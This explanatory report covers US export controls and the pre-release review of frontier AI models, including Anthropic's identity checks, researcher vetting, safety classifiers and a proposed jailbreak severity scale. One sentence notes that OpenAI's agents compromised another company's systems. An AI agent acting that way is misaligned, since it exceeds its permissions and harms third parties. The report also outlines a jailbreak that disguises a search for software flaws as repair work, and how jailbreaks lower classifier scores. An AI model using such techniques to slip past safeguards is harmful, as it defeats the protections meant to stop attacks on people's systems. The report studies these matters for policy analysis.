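Identity documents help only if the developer asks for the right ones. As Gizmodo's *Anthropic’s New ID Checks for Claude Won’t Save Fable 5* points out, driver's licences in most states do not show citizenship, and foreigners on visas can get them. A US passport would prove citizenship, but many Americans do not have one. A foreign passport does not prove that its owner is a foreign person, because she may also have a green card, refugee status or American citizenship. The developer would have to accept several kinds of document,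 check that each was genuine, and make sure that the person who showed it was the one using the account.

To illustrate with invented figures, suppose a developer has 100 million users, 40 million of whom are foreign persons. If its identity check wrongly passes 0.5% of the foreign persons, 200,000 of them can use the model. If it also wrongly rejects 2% of the other 60 million users, it shuts out 1.2 million people who are allowed to use the model. A stricter check would admit fewer foreign persons but reject more permitted users.

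The 200,000 would not be a random sample either, because the check would work best on the people the government was least worried about. A French accountant has little reason to cheat, while an intelligence service can forge papers or use someone else's.

### Penalties for letting someone in

ECRA allows a civil penalty for each violation of up to $300,000, adjusted for inflation ($374,474 in 2025), or twice the value of the transaction, whichever is greater. A person or company that breaks the rules wilfully also faces a criminal fine of up to $1 million per violation, and individuals can go to prison for up to 20 years. BIS can also ban a company from exporting.

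Civil liability does not depend on intent, so a developer could still commit a violation if its identity check let a foreigner through by mistake. If BIS counted each of the 200,000 users in the example as one violation, the maximum penalty, at $300,000 each, would be $60 billion. BIS would be very unlikely to seek anything close to that. Its fine against the disk-drive maker Seagate in 2023, for sales to the Chinese company Huawei, was $300 million, a BIS record at the time. But a developer that had measured its error rate would know in advance that some foreigners were getting in, which would make the violations harder to present as accidents.

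All this assumes that letting a foreigner use a hosted model is an export, which is doubtful.

### What Anthropic's identity checks collect

Anthropic changed its privacy policy in the same month as the order. The law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer wrote that the new policy allowed the company to collect data on citizenship and nationality, "presumably in an effort to comply with the directive".

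The dates and the wording of the policy both suggest otherwise. Anthropic published the change on 8 June, four days before the order, and it took effect on 8 July. ConductAtlas's comparison of the old and new texts shows that the new clause on "Verification Data" covers an image of the user's identity document, the information on it (such as the document number and date of birth), a photo or video of the user, a template of the user's face and the result of the check. The clause does not mention citizenship, though an image of a passport would show it. An Anthropic engineer, Thariq Shihipar, said the change had nothing to do with Fable 5 or Mythos 5. Gizmodo traces the plan to December 2025, when Anthropic said it would look for users under 18.

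The checks were also too limited to enforce a bar by nationality. An Anthropic spokesperson said they applied to a small group of users whose accounts the company had flagged but not banned, and gave those users a way to appeal (SC Media, *Anthropic updates privacy policy to require government ID for some users*, 2026). The July change covers only consumer accounts, not business plans or the developer platform (Anthropic, *Updates to our Privacy Policy*).

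Anthropic verifies some organisations. According to its *Identity verification on Claude*, an organisation gives its legal name, address and registration number, and only the person completing the check has to show a photo ID. Anthropic accepts driver's licences from both individuals and organisations. It asks for more from job applicants, and lists nationality and citizenship among the data it collects from them.

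Checking every customer's identity would create legal and security risks. Illinois law sets penalties of $1,000 to $5,000 per violation for companies that collect face templates without proper consent, and Facebook paid $650 million in 2021 to settle a case under it, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic’s new privacy policy collects biometric data from flagged Claude users*. Anthropic's contractor, Persona, stores the documents and selfies. A collection of passports and selfies from tens of millions of people would be valuable to a foreign intelligence service.

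Anthropic's ordinary rules depend on location and ownership instead. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Makes Location and Ownership Key to Claude Access* (2026) reports that people and businesses in unsupported places such as China cannot use Claude, and neither can companies elsewhere controlled by owners in those places. A Chinese citizen who lives in Berlin should therefore be able to keep her account. In November, some users with Chinese passports reported losing their accounts after an identity check, while others reported keeping theirs. These reports do not establish whether the passport or something else, such as an earlier login from China, led to the closures.

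### When another company sells the access

Anthropic also supplies Claude through cloud providers and authorised resellers, and other companies build it into their products. People who use Claude in these ways must follow Anthropic's *Usage Policy* (2026), but Anthropic may not know who they are.

Suppose the maker of the hospital's letter-scanning program buys a coding tool from a second company, which gets Fable 5 through a cloud provider. An engineer on a work visa asks the tool why long file names crash the program. Her question passes through two other companies before it reaches the model, neither of which deals with her directly. To keep her out, her employer would have to check its staff, and the tool company and the cloud provider would each have to get their customers to promise that this had been done.

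Her employer might not know that it was using a restricted model. *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, a guide to the order by the law firm Greenberg Traurig, warns that some products automatically adopt the latest model. It advises customers to search for every tool and automated agent that could send requests to either model, including under another name or as a fallback when a different model fails. It then recommends blocking or rerouting those requests and recording when this was done. The firm also suggests finding out which foreign employees and contractors could reach the models indirectly.

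It is less clear who would be liable if the engineer got through. The order bound only Anthropic, but a cloud provider that signs up its own customers helps decide who can use the model. The EAR also penalise anyone who causes, aids or permits someone else's violation. A cloud provider or customer that knowingly helped Anthropic break the order could therefore be liable, even if it received no letter itself. Nobody had to settle the question, because Anthropic switched off both models for everyone.

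### How many researchers would a staff bar affect?

The June order also cut off Anthropic's own foreign employees until the Commerce Department exempted them later that month. Just Security's *Vetting Foreign AI Talent* cites an estimate by the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a research group, that roughly 70% of leading AI researchers in the United States in July 2023 were foreign-born or foreign-educated. It also cites a study that found that 38% of the researchers who published at leading AI conferences such as NeurIPS 2024 had earned their first degree in China, up from 29% five years earlier.

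The 70% figure overstates the share of people who would need a licence, because it includes Americans who studied abroad and immigrants who have become citizens or permanent residents. The laboratories do not publish their own figures, so outsiders cannot tell how many of their researchers a bar on foreign nationals would stop from working.

Each licence covers one person, so a hypothetical laboratory with 300 researchers who needed licences would have to file 300 applications and keep each researcher away from the controlled work until BIS decided on their application.

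Exceptions to the EAR let companies show some controlled technology to nationals of partner countries without a licence, but there is no such exception for Chinese nationals. The State Department's arms rules are stricter, and its policy is to deny licences for Chinese nationals. A laboratory can't always predict whether a model's answer will fall under those rules. Just Security therefore expects that laboratories may have to exclude Chinese researchers from tests designed to draw weapons information from a model, though not from all use of the model.

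The number of licences a developer needs depends largely on what the government controls. If it controls only certain answers, most employees will never see one, so the developer needs licences for only a few jobs. The June order controlled the models themselves, so a foreign employee needed a licence even to ask Fable 5 to tidy up a spreadsheet.

### Technology control plans

Companies in other industries manage this problem with a technology control plan, which sets written rules on who may access controlled material and under what conditions. BIS looks for six elements in a plan: management commitment, physical security, information security, staff screening, training and regular self-evaluation. A chip company, for example, might keep its design files on a restricted server in a locked room, train staff not to discuss them with unlicensed colleagues, and check the records of who opened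 each file.

An AI laboratory needs to record more than which files employees open, because a model can produce controlled information that was never in a file. Employees may also work with unreleased models that are more capable than the public ones and have fewer safeguards. Just Security recommends logging employees' prompts to these models and the models' outputs. The logs discourage misuse, help the company detect violations, and provide the evidence it needs if it decides to report a violation to the government.

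For example, an Indian engineer might work on a visa at an AI laboratory, on a team that wants to test whether an unreleased model can write the script that takes over the hospital's server. The plan might let her keep working on the model's training code while a colleague with a green card runs that test. If the laboratory needed her for the test, it could apply for a licence and keep her away from the results until BIS replied. This would inconvenience her team, but she would keep her job and most of her access.

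### Judging people by their contacts

A plan also has to settle which employees the company trusts with its most sensitive material. The simplest rule is to exclude foreigners, or only citizens of certain countries. Just Security prefers to look at each person's contacts and conduct, and to look harder the more damage that person could do:

| What the employee can do | Proposed check |
|---|---|
| Ordinary work | Immigration status and government lists of restricted people |
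| Query unreleased models, or test them for cyber or weapons abilities | A review of contacts with certain foreign countries |
| Move the model weights or disable safeguards | A detailed questionnaire, continuing checks, and criteria adapted from those for government security clearances |

The middle level is based on the State Department's arms rules. One section of those rules lets foreign organisations already approved to receive arms data share it with employees of other nationalities, if they screen those employees for "substantive contacts" with particular countries. Such contacts include regular travel to those countries, continuing contact with their agents or citizens, and business or financial ties. The section shows that the government accepts this kind of screening, but because it applies to foreign organisations, it does not authorise an American laboratory to use screening in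 place of a licence.

Excluding people by nationality is cheap and hard to get wrong once the employer has seen the right documents. A review of an employee's contacts, by contrast, can miss a spy who hides them, and it cannot predict that a foreign government will later threaten the employee's parents.

A nationality bar does nothing about an American who is deep in debt or secretly paid from abroad. It also excludes every foreign researcher to stop a very small number of thieves, and it may push some of the honest ones towards foreign competitors. China is already recruiting top researchers through state programmes, including some with no previous ties to the country.

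Reviewing contacts would subject some nationalities to more scrutiny than others. A Chinese researcher who flies home every year to see her family would face more questions than an American in the same job, because she travels regularly and has continuing contact with Chinese citizens, but she would at least have the chance to answer the questions.

### California's rules on background checks

Most of the leading laboratories have their headquarters in California, where state law regulates background checks. An employer that uses an outside firm's investigative report on someone must tell that person in writing what the inquiry covers and get their written permission. The person can also ask for a copy of the report.

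These rules suit ordinary jobs, where an applicant may need to correct a mistake about an old employer, but they are awkward if the report explains why investigators suspect her of working for a foreign government. Tom Lyons of the 2430 Group, which counters economic espionage, told a Senate committee that the law can prevent companies from checking for foreign influence, because a counterintelligence assessment "is not something that should be shared with the employment candidate".

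Congress could override the state's procedures for a few sensitive AI jobs, as Just Security suggests. The federal government could also do the checks, keep the secret material and send the laboratory only a recommendation. In either case, a researcher might lose a job because of an error she never got to see, so the government would need to give her some other way to challenge the result.

### Federal help with vetting

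The Trump administration has considered both exclusion and vetting. According to a report in The Information that Just Security cites, officials suggested barring foreign employees at American laboratories from frontier models altogether. The industry objected, and Executive Order 14409, which President Trump signed on 2 June, did not include the idea. Ten days later, the letter to Anthropic barred the company's foreign employees from two models.

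Between those two dates, Trump signed a memorandum on AI in national security that allows agencies to help companies vet staff. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) told the Pentagon, the Energy Department, the Director of National Intelligence and the NSA to form partnerships with "willing private-sector companies" within 120 days, to help protect the most advanced AI technology. These partnerships "may include" help with vetting, shared intelligence on threats and joint exercises in attacking AI systems. The agencies could therefore meet the deadline without helping to vet anyone, and the memorandum gives companies no right to demand that help.

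The 120 days ran out in early October. No public sign of a vetting programme has appeared since July, though intelligence agencies could have started one without announcing it. The administration has also not publicly revived the general bar on foreign employees.

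## What did Anthropic agree to when the restrictions were lifted?

Anthropic agreed to look for security risks in its models, report malicious activity to the government and work with officials on future releases. It also trained a new safety classifier to block the technique in Amazon's report. None of its published commitments requires it to check users' nationality, and on 1 July it reopened Fable 5 to customers worldwide.

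### The two letters

Lutnick lifted the June order in two steps. On 26 June, after two weeks of daily talks, he wrote to Tom Brown, Anthropic's chief compute officer, that "appropriate safeguards" were in place for certain trusted partners to use Mythos 5. An annex named the partners, which Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026) puts at more than 100 US institutions, including major companies and government agencies. Anthropic no longer needed a licence to give Mythos 5 to these organisations, their foreign employees or its own foreign employees.

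The letter left the restrictions on Fable 5 in place. Read literally, it let a Canadian engineer at Anthropic work with Mythos 5, but Anthropic still needed a licence before she could use Fable 5, which had stronger safeguards.

Lutnick recorded one commitment in this letter, that Anthropic would work with the government on "protocols and standards and releases". Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* points out that he did not elaborate. He also reserved the right to adjust the licence requirement if circumstances changed, and to alter the list of partners "at any time".

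The second letter, dated 30 June, withdrew the licence requirement for both models, including for deemed exports. *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (Baran, 2026) reports that BIS had updated its evaluation of the risk of diversion. The letter credits Anthropic with three commitments. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) lists them from a copy that Reuters saw. Anthropic published a longer list the same day. The table draws on the letters and Anthropic's post.

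| What Anthropic agreed to do | Where it appears | Can the government enforce it? |
|---|---|---|
| Work with the government on protocols and standards for releases | Both letters; the second includes future models | Yes, by reimposing the licence requirement |
| Proactively detect and address security risks | 30 June letter | Yes, by reimposing the licence requirement |
| Report malicious activity to the government | 30 June letter | Yes, by reimposing the licence requirement |
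| Give officials early access to major new models and their safeguards, with Anthropic staff to help test them | Anthropic's post | Not directly |
| Tell officials about significant jailbreaks, and let them test the new safeguards built in response | Anthropic's post | Not directly |
| Share threat reports before publication, and join a government clearinghouse for software vulnerabilities | Anthropic's post | Not directly |
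| Provide research teams and computing power for joint work on AI security | Anthropic's post | Not directly |
| Help write a voluntary security standard for the industry | Anthropic's post | Not directly |
| Monitor the main channels for jailbreak reports around the clock, and start countering the most severe ones immediately | Anthropic's post | Not directly |

Anthropic describes its list as a mixture of existing work and new proposals. It had already worked with the government on testing models before release for nearly two years. It promised to give officials access before a broad release, but it did not promise to hold a model back if they objected.

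### What happens if Anthropic breaks a commitment?

Lutnick kept the right to bring back the licence requirement "should circumstances change or should Anthropic fail to adhere to its commitments". The law firm Spencer Fane quotes this passage in *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026) and notes that the letter sets no criteria for doing so and gives Anthropic no right to notice, a hearing or an appeal. The specific terms of the commitments are also secret, so outsiders cannot tell what would count as a breach.

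Breaking a commitment would not by itself be an export violation. If BIS had granted Anthropic a licence with conditions, breaking them would have violated the EAR and could have led to a fine. But Lutnick removed the need for a licence. Before the department could penalise Anthropic, it would have to issue a new order, and Anthropic would have to disobey it.

The reserved right adds little to the government's legal powers, since BIS can send another is-informed letter whether or not Anthropic keeps its commitments. A second order would also face the same legal objections as the first, especially the doubt about whether hosted access is an export. But the threat is strong in practice, because the first order took both models offline within hours and Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*,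 lists the risk of another shutdown among the things that could hinder that sale.

The threat probably also covers the promises that appear only in Anthropic's post. For example, if the company refused to let officials test a new model, Lutnick could call that a failure to work with the government on "protocols" for releases.

### How a safety margin works

Imagine a classifier that scores the danger of every request from 0 to 100 and blocks those above a set limit. Suppose that 100 of 100,000 requests are harmful. With the limit at 50, the classifier might block 90 of the harmful requests along with 500 harmless ones. With the limit at 20, it might block 99 of the harmful requests, but also 4,000 harmless ones. (These figures are invented.)

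The range between 20 and 50 is the safety margin, which Anthropic made much larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model.

The margin also limits what a jailbreak can achieve. Suppose a jailbreak makes any request look more innocent and lowers its score by 20 points. A ransomware request that would have scored 90 now scores 70, and the classifier still blocks it. A request that would have scored 30 now scores 10 and gets through, but it was probably harmless anyway. Anthropic believes that every jailbreak of Fable 5 reported by the end of June was of this minor kind.

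In a post after the relaunch, Anthropic set out four categories of request for its cyber classifiers. The hospital's letter-scanning program gives an example of each:

- **Prohibited use:** writing ransomware that locks the hospital's files. The classifiers should always block this, because it helps attackers far more than defenders.
- **High-risk dual use:** writing the script that takes over the hospital's server. Professional testers do this with permission, but Anthropic blocks it until it has better ways to tell who they are.
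- **Low-risk dual use:** finding the missing length check, if other models could find it too. Anthropic allows many such requests but blocks a large fraction of them as part of the safety margin.
- **Benign use:** adding the length check once somebody has pointed out that it is missing. The classifiers should allow this, and any block is probably a mistake.

The boundary between the two middle categories is hard to apply. Anthropic counts finding a flaw as high-risk if other widely available models could not easily find it. But a request to look for flaws in the hospital program looks the same whether the flaw turns out to be easy or hard to find. The boundary will also move whenever another company releases a better model.

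### What the new classifier blocks

Anthropic worked with the government to train a classifier to block the Amazon researchers' technique of presenting a search for flaws as repair work. Anthropic reports that the classifier blocks the technique in more than 99% of cases. In the remaining cases, the company says, the model may give some information, but not enough detail to help an attacker. Blocked requests still go to Opus 4.8, and the user gets a notice.

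The 99% figure applies to a single technique that Anthropic already knew about. It does not measure how well the classifier would stop a variation on that technique or a completely different one. People can phrase the same request in endless ways. Apostol Vassilev, a scientist at the US standards agency NIST, published a proof in June that no finite set of safeguards can stop every hostile prompt, according to *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* in the security newsletter Resilient Cyber.

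Anthropic does not give scores for CAISI's tests of the original and new safeguards or describe how CAISI ran them. Resilient Cyber writes that CAISI verified the 99% figure, which is a stronger claim than Anthropic makes.

### The cost in harmless requests

Genuine repair requests look much like Amazon's, and Anthropic acknowledged that the new classifier flags harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging, which Anthropic lists as benign. It did not say how much more often. At the launch on 9 June, Anthropic had said that Fable 5's safeguards were triggered in less than 5% of sessions on average. That figure covers all blocked subjects, including biology, and counts justified blocks as well as mistakes. It is also an average over all users, so a security engineer would probably be blocked far more often than an accountant. Resilient Cyber described one block, in which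 Opus 4.8 took over after Fable 5 was asked to find recent research on jailbreaks.

There seems to be no public figure for false refusals by the cyber classifier since July. The only later figure is for a different classifier. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) reports that an August update cut the number of biology questions passed to a weaker model by about 85%.

For security work, Anthropic has instead offered defenders other ways to use the model. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) announced that business customers could have Mythos 5 scan their own code through a product called Claude Security. The customer gets a list of flaws with suggested fixes but cannot talk to the model directly. The hospital program's maker could therefore use Mythos 5 to find the missing length check, but could not ask it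 for a script that exploits the flaw. Limiting what anyone can get from the product avoids some of the guesswork about users' intentions, but it also makes the product less useful to a professional tester who needs a working exploit to prove that a flaw is urgent.

### A scale for rating jailbreaks

Anthropic and the government had disagreed in June about how serious Amazon's finding was, and they had no common measure to settle it. In early July, Anthropic published a draft scale called Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS). It has five levels: CJS-0 (informational), CJS-1 (low), CJS-2 (medium), CJS-3 (high) and CJS-4 (critical). Each level is meant to be several times more serious than the one below. Assessors score a jailbreak on four criteria:

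- **Capability gain:** how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond the tools already available. The top score of 4 is for output that matches an expert's work or greatly speeds it up.
- **Breadth:** how many different targets or kinds of attack the same technique works on. A technique that works on only one vulnerability scores 0.
- **Ease of weaponization:** how little effort and skill with AI models it takes to turn the technique into a working attack.
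- **Discoverability:** how easily an attacker could learn the technique. A public technique gets full marks, while one that took months of specialist work, or that a trusted researcher has kept confidential, scores 0.

The sum of the scores gives the starting level. Assessors can raise it, for example if the jailbreak has exposed a critical flaw in widely used software, but they can't lower it. If the capability gain is 0, they stop there and rate the jailbreak CJS-0.

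Suppose someone posts a prompt on a public forum that gets Fable 5 to find the missing length check in the hospital program and write a test that crashes it. The prompt works the first time and on many other programs, so it scores high on breadth, ease and discoverability. But Opus 4.8 can find the same flaws and write the same tests without a jailbreak, so the capability gain is 0 and the prompt is rated CJS-0.

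Suppose a different prompt gets Fable 5 to write the complete takeover script, which no other available model can do. The capability gain might score 4. If the prompt works only on this flaw and the person who found the prompt has told only Anthropic, breadth and discoverability both score 0, and the starting level would probably be below critical. The level could rise if that person published the prompt, or if thousands of hospitals used the program.

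The rating also depends on the date. One of Anthropic's examples is Log4Shell, a flaw in widely used logging software. A jailbreak that led a model to discover it just before it became public in December 2021 would have been severe, but the same jailbreak today would be CJS-0 because every security scanner already detects the flaw.

On Anthropic's evidence, Amazon's finding would also have been CJS-0, since every model Anthropic tried could write the same exploit demonstration. The government might reasonably be wary of a scale whose main author had just argued that capability gain was what mattered. An assessor who suspected that the technique could be pushed further would have to use judgement to raise the level, which would bring back the original disagreement.

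Resilient Cyber makes a similar point about ownership, comparing the scale to one that software companies might run for flaws in their own products. It would prefer that an independent body run the scale, such as OWASP, a non-profit that is developing a broader scoring system for AI vulnerabilities. It also objects that the four criteria leave out what the jailbroken model is connected to. The same technique is far more dangerous against a model that can change a company's live systems than against a customer-service chatbot. Anthropic modeled the jailbreak scale on the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which rates software flaws from 0 to 10 and has had the same problem for years. A high CVSS score does not mean that anyone is exploiting the flaw or that attackers can reach it. The US government has stopped using those scores to set repair deadlines for federal agencies.

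Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other Glasswing partners helped Anthropic draft the scale. In November the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group whose founders include OpenAI as well as Anthropic, Google and Microsoft, proposed its own rating system. That system grades jailbreaks on capability gain, scope and ease of deployment (Ferreira, 2026, *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains*). The idea has therefore spread beyond Anthropic's partners with its main criteria intact. But rating jailbreaks remains an industry proposal, and the Commerce Department does not have to consult a jailbreak's rating before it restricts a model.

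### Did the conditions answer the government's concern?

Lutnick justified the June order by saying that foreign military-intelligence services might get hold of the models. The published conditions for Fable 5 do little to prevent that. A Chinese intelligence officer with an account opened in Canada could use the model in July much as he could have on 11 June. Anthropic must report malicious activity, but it can report only what it detects.

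The new classifier does not explain the change of mind either. It was trained to stop Amazon's technique, and blocking that technique made the world only slightly safer if Anthropic was right that it gave attackers nothing new. If officials were right that it opened the way to a cyber weapon, they had good reason to fear the next technique too, which the classifier was not trained to stop.

The arrangements for Mythos 5 addressed the concern about diversion better. The letter of 26 June limited the model to organisations that the government had approved, which would have kept out a partner like the South Korean company that officials distrusted. That limit lost its legal force on 30 June, but Anthropic did not then open the model to every partner. It said that day that it was still coordinating with the government on access for other Glasswing members in the United States and abroad, and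 in August it was still expanding the programme with US officials. The government therefore kept some influence over who could use the more dangerous product, even without a licence requirement.

The commitments most closely match the complaint that Anthropic had not taken officials seriously, which does not appear in the June order. They give the government earlier warning of new models and of attacks on them, and a company contact for both. This is useful to a security agency, and the undisclosed terms may go further. But Anthropic had offered much of this before, and Bove describes the outcome as a return to the status quo with a promise of closer cooperation. Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) is harsher, arguing that such volatility undercuts global AI safety and governance. Other developers could not learn from either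 letter how to avoid an order of their own.

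## What does the US government now ask before a release?

Since June 2026, the US government has asked developers to let it test their most capable hacking models for up to 30 days before other organisations get them. Participation is voluntary under President Trump's executive order, and the White House has kept the detailed rules secret. Critics on the left and right say the system is licensing in practice, because the Commerce Department could respond to a refusal with another export order.

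### What Executive Order 14409 provides

Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June, ten days before the Commerce Department restricted Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The order's third section gave several agencies 60 days to set up a classified test of models' hacking ability and a voluntary framework for working with developers (Federal Register, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, 2026).

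A model that passes a certain threshold on the test becomes a "covered frontier model". The NSA's director decides which models qualify after consulting the National Cyber Director, the president's science adviser and the head of CISA, the civilian cybersecurity agency. The threshold concerns only "advanced cyber capabilities", so as the order is written, a model that could help someone make a biological weapon but could not write exploits would not be covered.

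The AI Diffusion Rule used training compute as a stand-in for danger, whereas this test measures hacking skill directly. Because the test is classified, developers cannot train their models on its questions, but they also cannot tell from public information whether a model will be covered. The order also does not specify whether the NSA should test a model with its safeguards on, which could determine whether a model like Fable 5 is covered.

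Under the framework, a developer can:

- ask the government whether a model still in development is a covered frontier model;
- give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it to "other trusted partners";
- work with the government to choose those partners.

A draft of the order from May had set the period at 90 days.

Under the order, the 30 days come before release to the partners, although news reports often describe them as a review before public release. The public gets the model later, and the order does not set the length of time between the two releases. That interval is meant to give defenders a head start. For example, the maker of the hospital's letter-scanning program could use the model to find the missing length check and send out a corrected version before any attacker could buy access. Another section of the order directs CISA to help operators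 such as rural hospitals and community banks get covered models where appropriate.

The order has no criteria for choosing partners. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) proposes that NIST, the standards agency, publish criteria based on what an organisation does. It also objects that the NSA director both sets the threshold and decides which models meet it, with nobody outside to catch mistakes. It proposes that federally funded research centres, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, assess the models first. These centres do not depend on developers' money, but an extra assessment would add work to a 30-day period that is already short.

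The Congressional Research Service, which advises Congress, sees other weaknesses. It warns in *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) that major developers may decline to take part, that the review may be too short to identify the risks, and that storing sensitive details of many models in federal systems would give hackers a new target.

### What the clause against licensing does

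Under its final clause, nothing in the third section "shall be construed to authorize" a mandatory licensing, preclearance or permitting requirement for new AI models. The clause does not stop agencies from using powers they already have, so it does not guarantee that developers will never need permission.

The order's general provisions preserve those existing powers, including the Commerce Department's power to require export licences. Under the same provisions, the order creates no rights that anyone can enforce against the government in court, so a developer could not sue to enforce the clause. The export order of 12 June did not breach the clause, but it showed developers that the government could still use export controls to keep a model off the market.

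### The staggered release of GPT-5.6

The government asked for a staggered launch before the framework existed. OpenAI had planned to release GPT-5.6 to everyone in late June and had shown officials its plans and the model's capabilities. The White House's cyber and science policy offices then asked it to start with a small group of approved partners. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) calls this the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a launch in advance.

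OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told staff on 24 June that a limited preview was the best path to a wide release as soon as possible, according to The Information. The preview began two days later with about 20 companies.

Accounts differ on how much control officials had over the list. In a memo quoted by Quartz (2026), Altman told employees that the government was approving access "customer by customer". In its public announcement, OpenAI wrote only that the partners' participation "has been shared with the government". The memo implies that officials could reject a customer, but the announcement could also mean that OpenAI simply sent them the list.

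OpenAI complied but objected that this kind of process should not "become the long-term default", Engadget's *OpenAI launches a limited preview of GPT-5.6* reports. On 7 July the administration gave "the green light" for a broad launch, according to Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on OpenAI's GPT 5.6* (2026), and the model went on general release on 9 July. Altman described a "collaborative back and forth" with Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, and said OpenAI had made many changes during the talks, according to Fortune (2026).

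| Stage | What the executive order provides | What happened with GPT-5.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Government review | Access for up to 30 days before other trusted partners | OpenAI showed officials its plans and the model's capabilities |
| Trusted partners | Developer and government choose them together | About 20 companies, which Altman told staff the government was approving one by one |
| Public release | No role for the government | Release followed the administration's approval, 13 days after the preview began |

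The delay was short, and the partners could use the model throughout. But OpenAI waited for a government decision on public release, a step the order does not describe.

### A framework that only some companies have seen

On 3 August the White House announced that it had finished the framework by the deadline, but it did not disclose the contents. Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* reports that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had commented on a draft. On 4 August, officials went through the text with a group of companies that also included Meta and Nvidia. *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the companies at the meeting agreed to the arrangement.

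The public knows the framework's contents only through anonymous sources. Nolan's account suggests that the framework covers closed models that are "state of the art" and present a "national-security risk", but that it doesn't clearly define either term. "National-security risk" could cover much more than the hacking ability in the executive order. Officials from several parts of the administration share the work of reviewing models.

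The government reportedly wants to test each model as close to its launch state as possible. Testing a nearly finished model gives the best picture of what customers will get. But it also means reviewers find problems when the developer has the least time to fix them, and learn little about the risks while the developer is still using the model internally.

During the review, the model reportedly stays in a high-security environment with detailed access logs and limits on employees' access. Nolan takes this to mean that a developer's own staff might lose some access to their model. If so, the review would affect internal use, which many earlier AI regulation proposals ignored. The Hugging Face incident, in which OpenAI's agents compromised another company's systems, partly involved an unreleased model.

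#### Open-weight models

The framework reportedly exempts open-weight models made by US companies (Hess, 2026, *Open weight models excluded from US frontier model review*). Risk alone would suggest the opposite, because a developer can fix or switch off a hosted model if the review misses something, but cannot recall weights that people have downloaded. For open-weight models, only a test before release could prevent harm.

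There are practical reasons for the exemption. The open-weight models that worry Washington most come from Chinese companies such as DeepSeek and Moonshot AI, which probably wouldn't send unreleased models to the NSA. A review that applied only to American open-weight models would slow them down but not their Chinese competitors. American open-weight models have also mostly been less capable than the best closed ones, so few of them might reach the threshold.

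Developers of open-weight models disagree about whether the exemption helps them. It spares them a review, but some told Nolan that customers may prefer closed models that look "government-approved". Some do not know whether they could submit a model voluntarily.

#### Attempts to get the text

The executive order requires the government to classify the hacking test but contains no such requirement for the framework. A White House official told Axios that the administration would not necessarily "broadcast" the framework to everyone just because it was unclassified. Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* reports that only companies taking part in the process will get the details.

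Secrecy makes sense for the test questions and perhaps for the threshold. It is harder to justify for matters such as how an organisation becomes a trusted partner, how long officials may take to decide, or how a developer can contest a decision. A small company that expects to build a covered model next year cannot prepare for rules that its larger competitors have already read. Stan (2026) reports in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* that a coalition of left-wing and right-wing groups has called for publication.

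Protect Democracy, a non-profit group, sued federal agencies for the records, Hale (2026) reported on 3 September in *Federal agencies sued amid allegations Trump admin could be using AI framework*. The group soon received 132 pages. Marcus (2026) found that almost all of them were blacked out, in *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed*. The pages revealed little beyond the involvement of two White House technology officials, Michael Kratsios and Ethan Klein.

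The government then reached an agreement with the group about producing records. The Office of the National Cyber Director later declined to hand over key documents despite the agreement, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*. No public version of the framework has appeared.

### Releases since September

Much less is known about how the government has handled releases since the framework was finished. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September and rated it "Critical" for cybersecurity, so the model probably met the NSA's threshold. But there seems to be no public account of whether officials asked OpenAI to delay the release, helped choose the first users or approved the launch. The same is true of the other frontier models released between then and December.

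In *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI*, the only report that bears on the period, VandeHei (2026) writes that the NSA examines unreleased models more thoroughly than the public knows and sometimes slows them down. He adds that the administration has "rejected or pulled back several models", but he does not name them or say when this happened. He may be describing a series of unreported refusals, or he may be referring mostly to Fable 5, Mythos 5 and GPT-5.6.

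### Is this licensing in practice?

Under a licensing system, a company must get permission before it acts or face a penalty. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* argues that the United States now has such a system for frontier models. The left-leaning think tank concedes that no single step amounts to licensing. But officials set the standard a model must meet, decide who can use it early and approve its public release. Developers also know that Anthropic was subject to an export order, so a government request carries an implicit threat of another.

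The centre worries most about abuse. An administration could, for example, give one political party early access to a powerful model before an election, or hold back one company's model while approving one from a competitor in which the president's family has invested. With secret criteria, outsiders could not detect either. The centre does not claim that either has happened. It accepts that a president may sometimes need to restrict a dangerous model, and wants Congress to create a temporary power to do so, with mandatory disclosure and access to the courts.

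Some conservatives share this view. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, told Nolan that the administration was making a "behind-closed-doors de facto licensing regime" that could be more burdensome than President Biden's policy. Representative Lori Trahan, a Democrat who co-sponsored a bipartisan bill on frontier AI, objects mainly to the NSA's role and argues that oversight belongs in a civilian agency that people can question.

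The administration says the framework is voluntary, and the executive order supports that claim. No published rule penalises a developer for skipping the review. According to Fortune (2026), OpenAI also described its own case as voluntary, unlike Anthropic's. A staggered launch does not by itself show government pressure, because developers sometimes choose one. Anthropic kept Mythos Preview from the public in April, before the executive order existed.

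GPT-5.6 is harder to explain that way, because OpenAI had planned a public launch and changed its plans when the government asked. Altman's comment that this was the quickest path to a wide release suggests that he expected a refusal to cause a longer delay, though it is unclear why. He might have feared an export order, or wanted to keep good relations with a government that was also a customer.

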